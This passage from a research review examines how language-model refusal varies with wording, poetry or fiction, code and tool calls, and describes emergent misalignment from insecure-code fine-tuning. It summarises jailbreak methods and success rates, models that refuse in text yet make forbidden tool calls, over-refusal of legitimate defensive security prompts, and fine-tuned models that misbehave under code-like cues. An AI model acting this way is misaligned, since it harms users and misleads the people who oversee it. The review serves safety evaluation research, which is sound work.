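Several studies designed mainly to get past refusals also suggest that refusal depends on wording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) found that the models of the time often answered harmful requests when they were reworded in the past tense, though it compared up to 20 rewordings with one direct request. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues' *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) found that verse raised the average attack success rate across 25 models from 8% to 43%, but by only 3 percentage points for Anthropic's models and 7 for OpenAI's. Long, Peng and colleagues' *When Safety Alignment Fails to Generalize* (2026) tested language games, which alter the form of words by a rule, and found that safety training on one game did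 not carry over to slight variants of it. Luo, Shi and colleagues' *Voices Across Registers* (2026) reported that prompts written in subgenres of fiction had an average attack success rate of 73.1%, compared with 27.8% for six existing attacks, and that they still succeeded more often when the prompts were matched for length.

### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Whether a model refuses depends most on the content of the request, including exactly what the user asks for. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 265 requests that drew refusals on some attempts. When these were rewritten to ask for something harmless on the same topic, 263 got an answer every time. Only about 29 would have if rewriting had made no difference. A change of style that also makes the requested answer less dangerous could therefore lower refusal rates even if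 register has no effect.

Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, measured two other influences. They had a language model rewrite requests for help with research misconduct, changing one feature at a time, and kept the 116 rewrites that passed their checks. They then gave the originals and the rewrites to eight models.

Rewording an instruction as a question about whether the action was acceptable raised refusal from 52% to 88%. This is a larger change than in most of the style experiments, but the rewording also changed the task from producing a piece of work to giving a judgement, which a model can do by saying no. Comparisons of register should therefore keep the kind of help requested the same.

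How explicit a request is also affects refusal. Refusal rose from 49% to 65% when requests stated the facts that the finished work would conceal. Verse and fiction often rely on metaphor or leave things unsaid, so a request rewritten as either may be less explicit than the original. To control for this, a researcher could have people rate how clearly each version conveys the harm, then compare only versions with similar ratings.

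Changing a request's style can also make it longer, which gives the model more text to interpret. In Xiao and colleagues' data, the length of a style pattern correlated only weakly (0.129) with the increase in attack success, accounting for less than 2% of the variation. But style patterns are usually short, and turning a sentence into a scene or a news report can add far more text. Comparing the restyled request with a neutral version of the same length controls for this better than a statistical adjustment does.

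The judge can also create differences. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording a judge's instructions without changing their meaning could move the measured rate of harmful answers by more than 20 points, more than the Bengali gap. Using the same judge and instructions for both versions removes part of this problem, but the judge may still be more lenient towards a harmful poem than a harmful list, so people need to check a sample of answers in each register.

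Each version of a request should also get the same number of attempts. If a request has a 10% chance of success each time and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give it an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Comparing 20 attempts at a reworded request with one attempt at the original would then show 88% against 10%, even if the wording made no difference.

A full comparison also needs harmless requests in the same registers, as in Klerings and colleagues' two-by-two test. The Bengali benchmark has none.

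### How far the findings hold for newer models

The models that Xiao and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small by current standards. Among these models, the increase in attack success was not significantly related to size or release date. This is a reason to doubt that the effect disappears as models improve, but the result may not hold for models with new kinds of safety training.

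OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test set came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, so the improvement is not just memorisation of known attacks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, another 2026 model, kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful single-message requests.

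These results make it unlikely that the attack success rates from older studies still apply to the leading models. They are less informative about register, because OpenAI groups its fixed tests by area of risk (biology, violence and cybersecurity), and an average for one area could hide a weakness to requests written in a particular style. OpenAI also says that its older standard tests had become relatively saturated. When scores are already near the maximum, a test can't show a modest effect of style, as with the toy model's plainly harmful requests.

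Meguimtsop and Acuna used less clear-cut requests and found that wording still mattered in eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models refused 85% of the most openly worded requests but only 33% of the most covert ones. When asked separately, they identified 91% of the covert requests as misconduct, so a failure to recognise misconduct explains little of the gap. Across all levels of openness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% of the requests it had identified as misconduct, while the older GPT-4o helped with 72.5%.

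Refusal therefore still depends on wording in models newer than those in which researchers first measured the effect, at least when a request does not spell out the misconduct. But explicitness is different from register. To test register, researchers would need to give current leading models borderline requests in several registers, keeping the content and explicitness the same.

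## Refusal when the request is for code

When Xiao and colleagues added style patterns to harmful requests, asking for code in the answer raised the attack success rate by 3.5 points on average, less than asking for a poem or a news story. A user can also write the request itself as code, for instance by typing the first line of a function for the model to complete. The two are easy to confuse because some tests do both at once.

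| | Answer is an explanation | Answer is a program |
|---|---|---|
| Request in English | "Why does dough rise?" | "Write a program that works out how much yeast a dough needs." |
| Request in code | a comment in a source file that asks why dough rises | the line `def yeast_needed(flour_grams):`, for the model to complete |

If the model refuses less often in the bottom row than in the top row, it probably handles harmful requests worse when they look like code. Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation predicts this, since safety data consist mainly of chat. A lower refusal rate in the right column than in the left would need another explanation, because people can ask for a program in ordinary chat English. The model's training might have included few examples of refusing programming tasks, as the categories in Olmo 3's training data suggest.

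### Requests written as code

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *CodeAttack* that the leading models of the time usually answered harmful requests rewritten as code to complete, and that safety weakened further as the input became less like natural language. Tests in *CodeMimicry* (2026) suggest that models still lack robust safeguards for code. The paper attributes this to safety training that relies mostly on natural language.

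In both studies, though, the researchers designed their inputs to get past refusals, and such inputs usually differ from a plain request in more than form. To measure the effect of code form alone, a researcher would write each harmful request both as an English sentence and as an ordinary unfinished function, with both versions asking for the same program and stating its purpose equally clearly.

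### Explanations and programs

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 public collections of prompts that test whether models refuse to write malicious software. The collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and some mix requests for programs with requests for knowledge. For example, a prompt about keyloggers, programs that secretly record what someone types, might ask the model to write one or to explain how they work. Someone still has to turn an explanation into a program, whereas code may work as written. Young and Moody argue that a single refusal rate for a mixed collection combines two different behaviours.

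They cite their own benchmark of 13 coding models, which refused nearly all requests for harmful explanations but fewer of the matching requests for code. The refusal rate for code was 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points lower, depending on the model.

The benchmark was unpublished when Young and Moody cited it in May 2026, and it doesn't seem to have been published since. Until it is, other researchers can't check how closely the requests matched or how the benchmark identified refusals. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) suggests that the two kinds of request may trigger different refusal pathways inside models, but it defers to the same benchmark for the test of behaviour.

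Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, tested whether language models can consistently distinguish requests for code from requests for knowledge. Five models labelled 6,675 prompts from eight collections, and at least four of them agreed on 95% of the prompts. A panel of five other models had already labelled 3,133 of these prompts, and the two panels' majority labels matched on 94% of them.

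Even with reliable labels, the two groups of prompts aren't comparable. All 473 prompts from a collection called RMCBench ask for code, while 393 of the 520 from AdvBench, a general set of harmful requests, ask for knowledge, so comparing the groups' refusal rates would partly compare the collections. During labelling, a content filter, apparently from one model's provider, rejected 115 AdvBench prompts but only one from RMCBench. The filter may be worse at detecting requests for malicious code, or it may react to the subjects and wording of the AdvBench prompts.

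The labels for refusal are less well tested. None of the 13 collections reports Fleiss' kappa for them, a measure of agreement among several judges that corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa (κ) can mislead when almost every item belongs in one category. If two judges each label 99% of answers as refusals at random, they will agree 98.02% of the time (0.99² + 0.01²). If they actually agree on 98% of answers, κ is (0.98 − 0.9802) / 0.0198, or about −0.01. Young and Moody found this effect in their code labels for four collections where over 99% of prompts ask for code. There, κ was close to zero, although pairs of judges agreed 85% to 99% of the time on average. A study of a model that refuses nearly everything should therefore report raw agreement as well.

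### One instruction, two datasets

Refusal can also vary widely when every prompt contains code and asks for code. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) gave secure Python programs to three sizes of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder and asked for versions with a common database vulnerability. Such requests can be legitimate, since researchers need vulnerable code to train software that detects it. Each prompt contained a description of the program, its code and a standard instruction. The table shows the average refusal rate over three runs.

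| Model size | 20 programs from PromSec | 50 programs from SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0% | 6.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 73.3% | 4.7% |
| 14 billion parameters | 100% | 100% |

The PromSec programs are fairly long web applications handling several kinds of page request, while the SafeCoder programs are short snippets that use a wider range of database libraries. Carleo and colleagues suggest that the longer programs look more like the harmful examples in safety training. The harm may also be easier to see in the longer programs. One PromSec description mentions registration and login pages, which makes it clear that the vulnerability would put people's accounts at risk. By contrast, one SafeCoder snippet only looks up a file's number in a database.

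Length, subject and description all differed between the datasets, so it isn't clear from the study which of them mattered. Twenty prompts is also a small sample, and repeating them three times adds little information. The margin of error on the 73% is about 20 points either way, but even the bottom of that range is far above 5%.

Code form and code output cannot explain the contrast, because both datasets have them. The prompts with more code also drew more refusals, the opposite of what one would expect if code simply suppressed refusal. As with the borderline requests in the toy model, context mattered only where the model neither refused everything nor answered almost everything.

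### Refusals in real use

*WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) studied 82,843 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 that contain code. The researchers identified refusals by their wording. Phrases such as "I cannot" appeared in 1,085 conversations, apologies in 533, and mentions of illegality in 152, security reasons in 41, malware in 34 and policy violations in 14. Some of the "I cannot" replies turned down tasks because they were too large or poorly specified, not for safety reasons. It is unclear whether the refusals occurred in the original conversations or when the researchers sent the prompts again, so the counts don't give a refusal rate.

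Khanmohammadi and colleagues also say that ChatGPT often refused to write attack code but readily wrote vulnerable code, though they give no figures. The 7-billion-parameter model similarly complied when asked to weaken short snippets. The purpose of attack code is usually easier to recognise than that of vulnerable code, which can look like any other code.

*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found explicit refusals in 138 of 450 conversations (30.7%). This isn't a general rate, because the researchers chose conversations in which users seemed to misunderstand what the assistant could do. Refusals were most common, at 62.9%, when users wanted something other than text. In one conversation, the model refused to collect data from a website because this "is unethical and against the policies of OpenAI", when it actually couldn't do so because it had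 no internet access. Sorting refusals by their stated reasons can therefore count a lack of ability as a safety refusal.

Mistaken refusals are easier to identify when researchers know why people are asking. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt had a legitimate purpose, though not all asked for code. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for prompts about making systems harder to attack and zero for prompts about analysing logs.

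The models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. But the percentages imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained these words, and that those prompts account for only roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues also predicted refusals from text embeddings, with an AUROC of 0.83, and from keywords, with an AUROC of 0.57. Guessing gives 0.50, so the models were responding to more than a list of suspicious words.

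Telling the models that the work was authorised seems to have made them more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8% of prompts that made this claim, but only 13.7% when the researchers reworded the same prompts to leave it out. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers make them too.

Attackers and defenders discuss the same things in a similar technical register. If models refused less whenever a conversation became technical, defenders would rarely be refused. The three models are old, so newer ones may handle these requests better.

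### Bias expressed in code

A program can also apply a judgement that a model would decline to state in prose. For example, a function that scores job applicants could subtract points from women without containing any sentence about women's abilities.

*Code Red!* (2025) tested 70 models on 509 harmful programming prompts of 26 kinds, including requests for biased code. OpenAI's models sometimes returned an error that flagged the prompt as harmful, mostly when it asked for biased code. The researchers suspect that a separate system produced these errors, which they counted as harmless responses. A low rate of biased code from these models could therefore be due to that system rather than the models' own training.

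Booz Allen Hamilton's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the user appeared to work for the US government, with one producing 130% more vulnerabilities. The Chinese models also refused to build software on topics sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party but completed identical tasks about Russia. Booz Allen is a consultancy that works for the US government, and it tested only one American model for comparison. If the results hold up, changing the political subject of a request can trigger a refusal even when the user is asking for the same kind of software.

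### Other explanations for lower refusal

Young and Moody's benchmark suggests that models generally refuse fewer requests for code, but this might be because code has more legitimate uses rather than because of its register. In *Code Red!*, models gave harmful answers to nearly half of the requests for remote access tools, far more than for most other malware. The prompts described an illicit use, but the researchers point out that technicians use such tools to support and manage computers. All the prompts were about programming, so the difference in harmful answers comes from what the software does.

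Models may also fail to recognise the harm in a programming task. *Code as a Weapon* includes 1,377 prompts that look like ordinary developer requests and never state a malicious purpose. A model that answers one may not have recognised any danger. Researchers could check this by asking the model separately whether the request is harmful, as Meguimtsop and Acuna did with scientific misconduct. If the model recognises the harm but writes the program anyway, the problem is in how it decides whether to refuse.

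Coding models also receive different training from general chat models. Training that rewards finished programs might weaken refusal mainly for code, though a difference between models can't explain why one model treats two kinds of request differently. The three coding models in *Code Red!* did not stand out as a group. When the 70 models are ranked from least to most by share of fully harmful answers, these three come 20th, 49th and 62nd, but three models are too few to rule out an effect. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) shows that training can change how models handle code requests. Its defence, applied while five models were trained on harmful data, reduced harmful answers and cut refusals of harmless requests from 10.5% to 2.7% on average.

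The way answers are scored can also make models look safer on requests for code than on requests for prose. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reprints the judge's instructions for HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. If a request involves programming, an answer counts as harmful only if it contains relevant code, though the code may have errors. The same detailed explanation could therefore count as harmful if the user asked for an explanation but harmless if the user asked for a program.

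Counting only refusals can make a model look less safe than it is, since a model that refuses less does not necessarily give more harmful answers. In *Code Red!*, Google's Gemma 2 models rarely refused, but they also rarely gave harmful answers.

*Code Red!* sorts responses into refusals, harmless answers, harmful answers with a warning and harmful answers without one. Three people who labelled 1,000 responses agreed closely, and their few disagreements mostly involved overlooked warnings or the boundary between refusals and harmless answers. Applying these labels to matched requests for all four combinations of request form and answer type would show whether changing the form or the answer type lowers refusal, and whether it also leads to more harmful answers.

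## Refusal in chat compared with tool calls

A tool call is an instruction that software carries out as soon as the model writes it, whereas a harmful program written by a chatbot does nothing until someone runs it. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. If a bakery's assistant has a tool for ordering flour and the owner asks for ten kilos, the model might write `{"name": "order_flour", "arguments": {"kilograms": 10}}`. The software reads this line, places the order and reports the result to the model. Developers often call a model that works this way an agent.

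In chat, the model might write, "I've ordered ten kilos of flour for you." The tool call has much the same content, but it is written for a program, so it has no pronouns, tense or politeness. The situation of use has changed, and so has the register, though, as with code, the strict grammar leaves the model little choice of wording. The model's input changes register too, because developers usually describe the tools in JSON.

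The task also changes, from saying something to doing something. A model with tools can refuse in words or by not making the call. A difference in refusal between chat and tool use could therefore come from the register of the input, the register of the output or the move from talking to acting.

### Matched requests with and without tools

For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. The prompts form sets of three: a chat version, a version for a model with tools, and a second tool version that puts more pressure on the model. The researchers ran the 384 harmful sets on five open models.

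Each domain has five tools, such as one for retrieving patient records. Twenty fixed rules, one per tool, are short programs that check a call's tool name and arguments to determine whether it is unsafe, for example because it requests protected data or leaves out a required authorisation. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools. Claude Opus 5 identified the refusals in chat.

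The main measure is conditioned divergence:

conditioned divergence = sets refused in chat whose tool run is unsafe / sets refused in chat

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat (75.3%). When given tools, it made unsafe calls for 150 of those 289 requests, a conditioned divergence of 51.9%. The table gives the results for the ordinary tool version, overall and under three system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

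| Model | Refused in chat | Divergence, overall | Neutral system prompt | Safety reminders | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Safety reminders reduced the divergence between chat and tool calls in every model, though only slightly in Mistral. Encouraging tool use increased the divergence in Mistral and Command R but reduced it in the other three. Adding pressure increased it only in Qwen and Mistral, so most of the divergence was already there without the pressure.

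Gupta and colleagues conclude that refusal in chat is a poor guide to safety with tools. This is true for comparisons between models, since Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat but their tool calls diverged from their chat refusals by very different amounts. Within a model, a refusal in chat somewhat predicts safer tool calls. The published rates imply that Llama made unsafe calls for about 48% of the requests it had not refused in chat and 23% of those it had refused. For Qwen, the figures were about 62% and 52%.

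A model can also score well just by rarely using tools. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also tended not to use tools for harmless requests.

The biggest weakness of the comparison is that the wording of the prompts changed along with the availability of tools. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the tool prompts ask for specific ones. Because refusal depends on phrasing, it would differ somewhat even between two chat versions of the same request. The dataset includes a reworded version of each request, so it should be possible to measure how much difference rewording alone makes.

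### The refusal signal with tools

To look for a cause, Gupta and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each of the five models from harmful and harmless chat prompts. In every model except Llama, the tool version of harmful requests scored lower on this direction than the chat version.

Low scores also predicted unsafe calls, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. AUC is another name for AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe run scores lower than a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose two unsafe runs score 2 and 5, and two safe runs score 4 and 7. The unsafe run scores lower in three of the four pairs of an unsafe and a safe run, so the AUC is 0.75.

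The researchers then tested whether the lower score caused the unsafe calls. They set each tool run's score to its value in the matching chat prompt and had the model respond again. This removed 13% of unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma, which had made only about 39 unsafe calls. When an unsafe call disappeared, the model usually made no call instead of a safer one. The direction seems to have more effect on whether a model acts than on how safely it acts.

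The refusal direction did not control refusal well even in chat, so this test is weak evidence that a weaker refusal signal explains only a small part of the gap. Removing the direction should make a model refuse less. Command R's refusal rate for harmful requests did fall, from 68% to 33%, but Qwen's rose from 78% to 94%, and Gemma's also rose. Adding the direction at its natural strength should make a model refuse harmless requests, but Mistral and Gemma refused almost none. In Llama, the direction computed from tool prompts had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 to the one from chat, so restoring the chat signal may have been the wrong intervention. Llama also made unsafe calls in 61% of the runs used for this test, compared with 29% in the main comparison, an unexplained difference.

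The failed reversals are therefore weak evidence about refusal in general. A better measure of the refusal signal might explain more of the gap, or the gap might have another cause.

### Which part of the change matters

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, used identical prompts with and without tools, so that differences in wording would not affect the comparison. The prompts asked for bank transfers under a rule limiting each payment to $1,000. Llama 3.1 70B never advised breaking the rule in text, but with tools it broke the rule or tried to in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the type of request. With tools, Mistral 7B did so in 0% to 76% of cases. According to the abstract, both models complied perfectly in text, but the results show that Mistral gave advice that broke the rule in up to 18% of cases. For urgent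 requests, its rate was 18% both with and without tools. The study covers only one task, and the models may have been worse at applying a rule while acting than at refusing harm.

In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) split the change from chat to tool calls into steps. They gave eight open models harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of tasks for agents. In one condition, the system prompt described the model as an agent but gave it no tools. In another, the model could see the tools, but the request included an instruction to answer in English prose. In the last, the request included an instruction to call the tools. The table shows refusal rates for four of the models.

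| Model | Chat | Described as an agent | Tools visible, prose requested | Told to call tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

Describing the model as an agent had little effect. Making tools visible lowered refusal in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points, even though the models were supposed to answer in prose. This step accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, so the instruction to write tool calls is not the only cause. However, the researchers used a judge model to score the first two conditions and checked for particular tool calls in the other two, so some of the drop at the third condition could come from the change in scoring method.

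A harm direction computed from chat prompts separated harmful from harmless tool prompts with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, so the models still represented harm in tool prompts. But Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models refused at much lower harm scores in chat than with tools. The toy model behaves similarly. It refuses when d + 0.4r > 0.5, so danger (d) must exceed 0.1 when r is +1 and 0.9 when r is −1.

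The comparison assumes that a given harm score means the same thing in both settings. This is uncertain, because the harm directions from chat and tool prompts had cosine similarities of only 0.22 to 0.71. Even so, the result suggests that the two settings differ more in the decision to refuse than in the recognition of harm.

### The same tools in JSON and in plain text

A tool description gives the model information about what it can do, but it also puts JSON into the input. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Tool Specifications Matter*, the closest of these studies to a test of register. They rewrote JSON tool descriptions as plain text with the same names, functions and arguments. The flour tool might become "order_flour(kilograms): Order flour. kilograms: the amount to order." They also made a version that kept the JSON but replaced the meaningful words with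 invented ones.

The researchers computed a refusal direction from chat prompts and measured how well it separated harmful from harmless requests in each format. The table gives the AUROC.

| Input | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Chat, lengthened to match | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Tools in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Same tools in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
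| Invented words in JSON | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

Switching from JSON to plain text recovered between half and four-fifths of the drop in refusal relative to chat. Removing the meaning while keeping the JSON recovered little or nothing. Length explains only a small part of the drop. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate JSON descriptions with taking action.

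These scores don't establish that the format changes behaviour, because the direction came from ordinary chat and might work less well on any unfamiliar format, whether or not the model refuses less. A steering experiment on Llama gives more direct evidence. The researchers calculated the average difference in activations between the JSON and plain-text versions of harmful requests, then subtracted it while the model answered with JSON tools. Refusals rose from 5% to 47.5%, and harmful calls fell from 95% to 45%. Doubling the strength made 77.5% of the outputs unusable. The researchers did not test a random vector for comparison, so subtracting any vector might produce some of the change.

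They also had four models judge whether each AgentHarm request was safe before acting on it. The models refused an average of 70.6% of harmful requests when the tool descriptions at this stage were in plain text, compared with 45.0% when they stayed in JSON. However, GPT-5.4 mini refused more often with JSON (66.4%) than with plain text (57.4%).

Format therefore appears to matter in several models, but the plain-text version removed data types and nesting as well as JSON punctuation, so it is still unclear which feature of the format is responsible. Testing a harmless text in JSON with no tools in it would help separate the effect of register from the effect of signalling that action is possible.

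### Refusing and acting in the same run

Matched studies compare two separate runs, whereas Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, looked for models that refuse in words and make a forbidden tool call in the same run. They tested six models that were leading in February 2026 in six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and finance. In each field, five of the seven harmful scenarios used known jailbreak techniques, and the other two were direct requests.

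The system prompt had a large effect here too. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs with a neutral prompt, 73% with safety instructions and 16% with encouragement to use tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranged from 74% to 95%. Safety instructions helped all six models, but in 219 runs with those instructions, the model still refused in writing and also made a forbidden call.

When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%). Claude's rate was 7.2%. These rates measure how often a text refusal came with a forbidden call, which resembles conditioned divergence but is not the same. The benchmark has no condition without tools, so it can't show how much tools weaken refusal. It also scores text written after the calls, so a model might look up confidential records and then decline to reveal them. That is still a breach, but it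 is different from ignoring its own refusal.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found contradictions that this sequence cannot explain. They gave seven small open models harmful requests and a tool for fetching a web page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn, before seeing the page. Fetching a page does little harm by itself, so these contradictions may matter less than they would with a tool that sends money.

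A model that avoids tools is not necessarily safe. With a neutral system prompt, Claude used no tools in 74% of runs in Cartagena and Teixeira's benchmark. Among runs with at least one call, each of the six models was safe only 11% to 24% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 appeared safer when encouraged to use tools, largely because it unexpectedly used them less. In Nawal and colleagues' study, Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests but gave harmful answers to 67.2%, mostly using information from its training.

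Training a model to refuse in text can still make it less likely to carry out harmful tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless answers, with no tool calls in the data. In three models, the rate of harmful calls fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while harmless tool use stayed at 95% or more. The other four lost much of their harmless tool use or produced broken calls. The study trained each model only once, so it doesn't show how reliably refusal transfers from text to tools.

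### What developers report

Developers now report safety results for agents separately from those for chat. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests in agentic settings, such as requests for help with fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in its programming agent, Claude Code, much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. Results for chat can change differently. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

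Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful chat requests better with the safety instructions used on claude.ai than without a system prompt. Separate scores for chat and agents can show whether each is improving. To measure the gap between them, a developer would have to give the model the same requests in both settings, with the same system prompt, and report how many of the requests it refused in chat led to unsafe tool calls.

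## Misaligned behaviour that appears in code-like contexts

The studies discussed so far tested how models respond to harmful requests. A model can also behave badly when the request is harmless, for example by suggesting a crime to someone who only asked how to make money quickly. Researchers have produced models that do this mainly when the prompt resembles code.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Broad misbehaviour that results from training on one narrow fault is called emergent misalignment. The same code did not have this effect on the original tests when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate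 purpose, such as teaching a class.

Most studies of the problem use the same eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. Another model scores each answer for alignment and coherence on scales from 0 to 100. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes gibberish.

The original models already gave more misaligned answers in code-like contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, report that GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when prompts suggested coding. They then tested whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only confine it to those contexts.

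### Diluting insecure code with chat

The first remedy was to mix the insecure code with harmless chat. Dubiński and colleagues took users' messages from a public collection of helpful conversations and had GPT-4.1 answer them. They varied the share of insecure code from 0% to 100%, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture, and repeated each run at least three times.

They then asked the eight questions 100 times each, with and without a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string (text inside quotation marks). The questions had nothing to do with programming.

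| Insecure code in the mix | Answer format | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Python string | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Python string | 25.0% | 43.3% |
| Any share up to 90% | no instruction | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |

A developer who used only the standard questions would have concluded that the chat data had almost eliminated the problem. Dubiński and colleagues call the remaining behaviour conditional misalignment, because it appears only when the prompt contains cues resembling the training data. The Python instruction alone doesn't cause it, since GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same instruction before fine-tuning.

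Fine-tuning may change a model's behaviour everywhere or only in contexts that share features with the training data. If that data contains both insecure code and chat examples of good behaviour, a model that behaves badly only in code-like contexts can fit both. A model that behaved the same way everywhere, whether well or badly, would predict one of them poorly.

A mix with only 5% insecure code still produced some conditional misalignment, and GPT-4o's rate barely rose as the share of insecure code increased from 20% to 90%. On some questions, adding more insecure code lowered the rate. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same overall pattern as the two GPT models.

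### Adding chat training afterwards

A developer who discovers the fault late might train the model further on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 ordinary chat examples. After 10,000 chat examples, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when it was told to write a Python string, about ten times its rate without that instruction.

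The chat training therefore removed most of the effect but not all of it. The remaining effect needs careful interpretation because it rests on about ten of 2,400 answers (0.41%, across three runs of 800), compared with about one without the instruction. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved similarly, DeepSeek even after about 43,000 chat examples, which strengthens the case for a lasting effect.

In an earlier OpenAI paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that further training on about 120 examples of secure code brought misalignment close to zero in a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. They tested with the standard questions, which had no code-like cues, so they could have missed conditional misalignment.

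### Is register the trigger?

The Python instruction introduces the topic of programming, imposes a format and includes a placeholder line. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an insecure-code training example that contains the same line. The model could be responding to the topic, the format or the exact wording of the placeholder.

Dubiński and colleagues tried three other cues. Two put the question inside a code template, one for a web application and one for a short list of variables to fill in. The third added a plain-English note that the user was a professional Python programmer. All three raised misalignment in the models trained on mixtures. In GPT-4o, the templates tended to have the strongest effect and the note a more moderate one.

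The note mentions programming but contains no code, so the topic alone can trigger some misalignment. The templates have a stronger effect, which suggests that the form of code adds to it. But the templates also resemble the training prompts more closely in other ways, since those prompts often contained unfinished code to complete. This comparison therefore can't show whether the model is responding to code in general or to that kind of exercise.

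Another experiment used topic as the cue. Dubiński and colleagues generated recipes in which fish and seafood dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. Both kinds were ordinary recipes answering a chat request, so they had the same genre and register. They then fine-tuned models on mixtures of the two and asked the standard questions with and without a mention of fish or the sea.

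When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the training mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to someone who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. The rate was zero for matching questions unrelated to the sea. None of these questions asked for a recipe, so the topic triggered misalignment even when the genre changed. GPT-4.1 also gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so its misalignment was only partly conditional.

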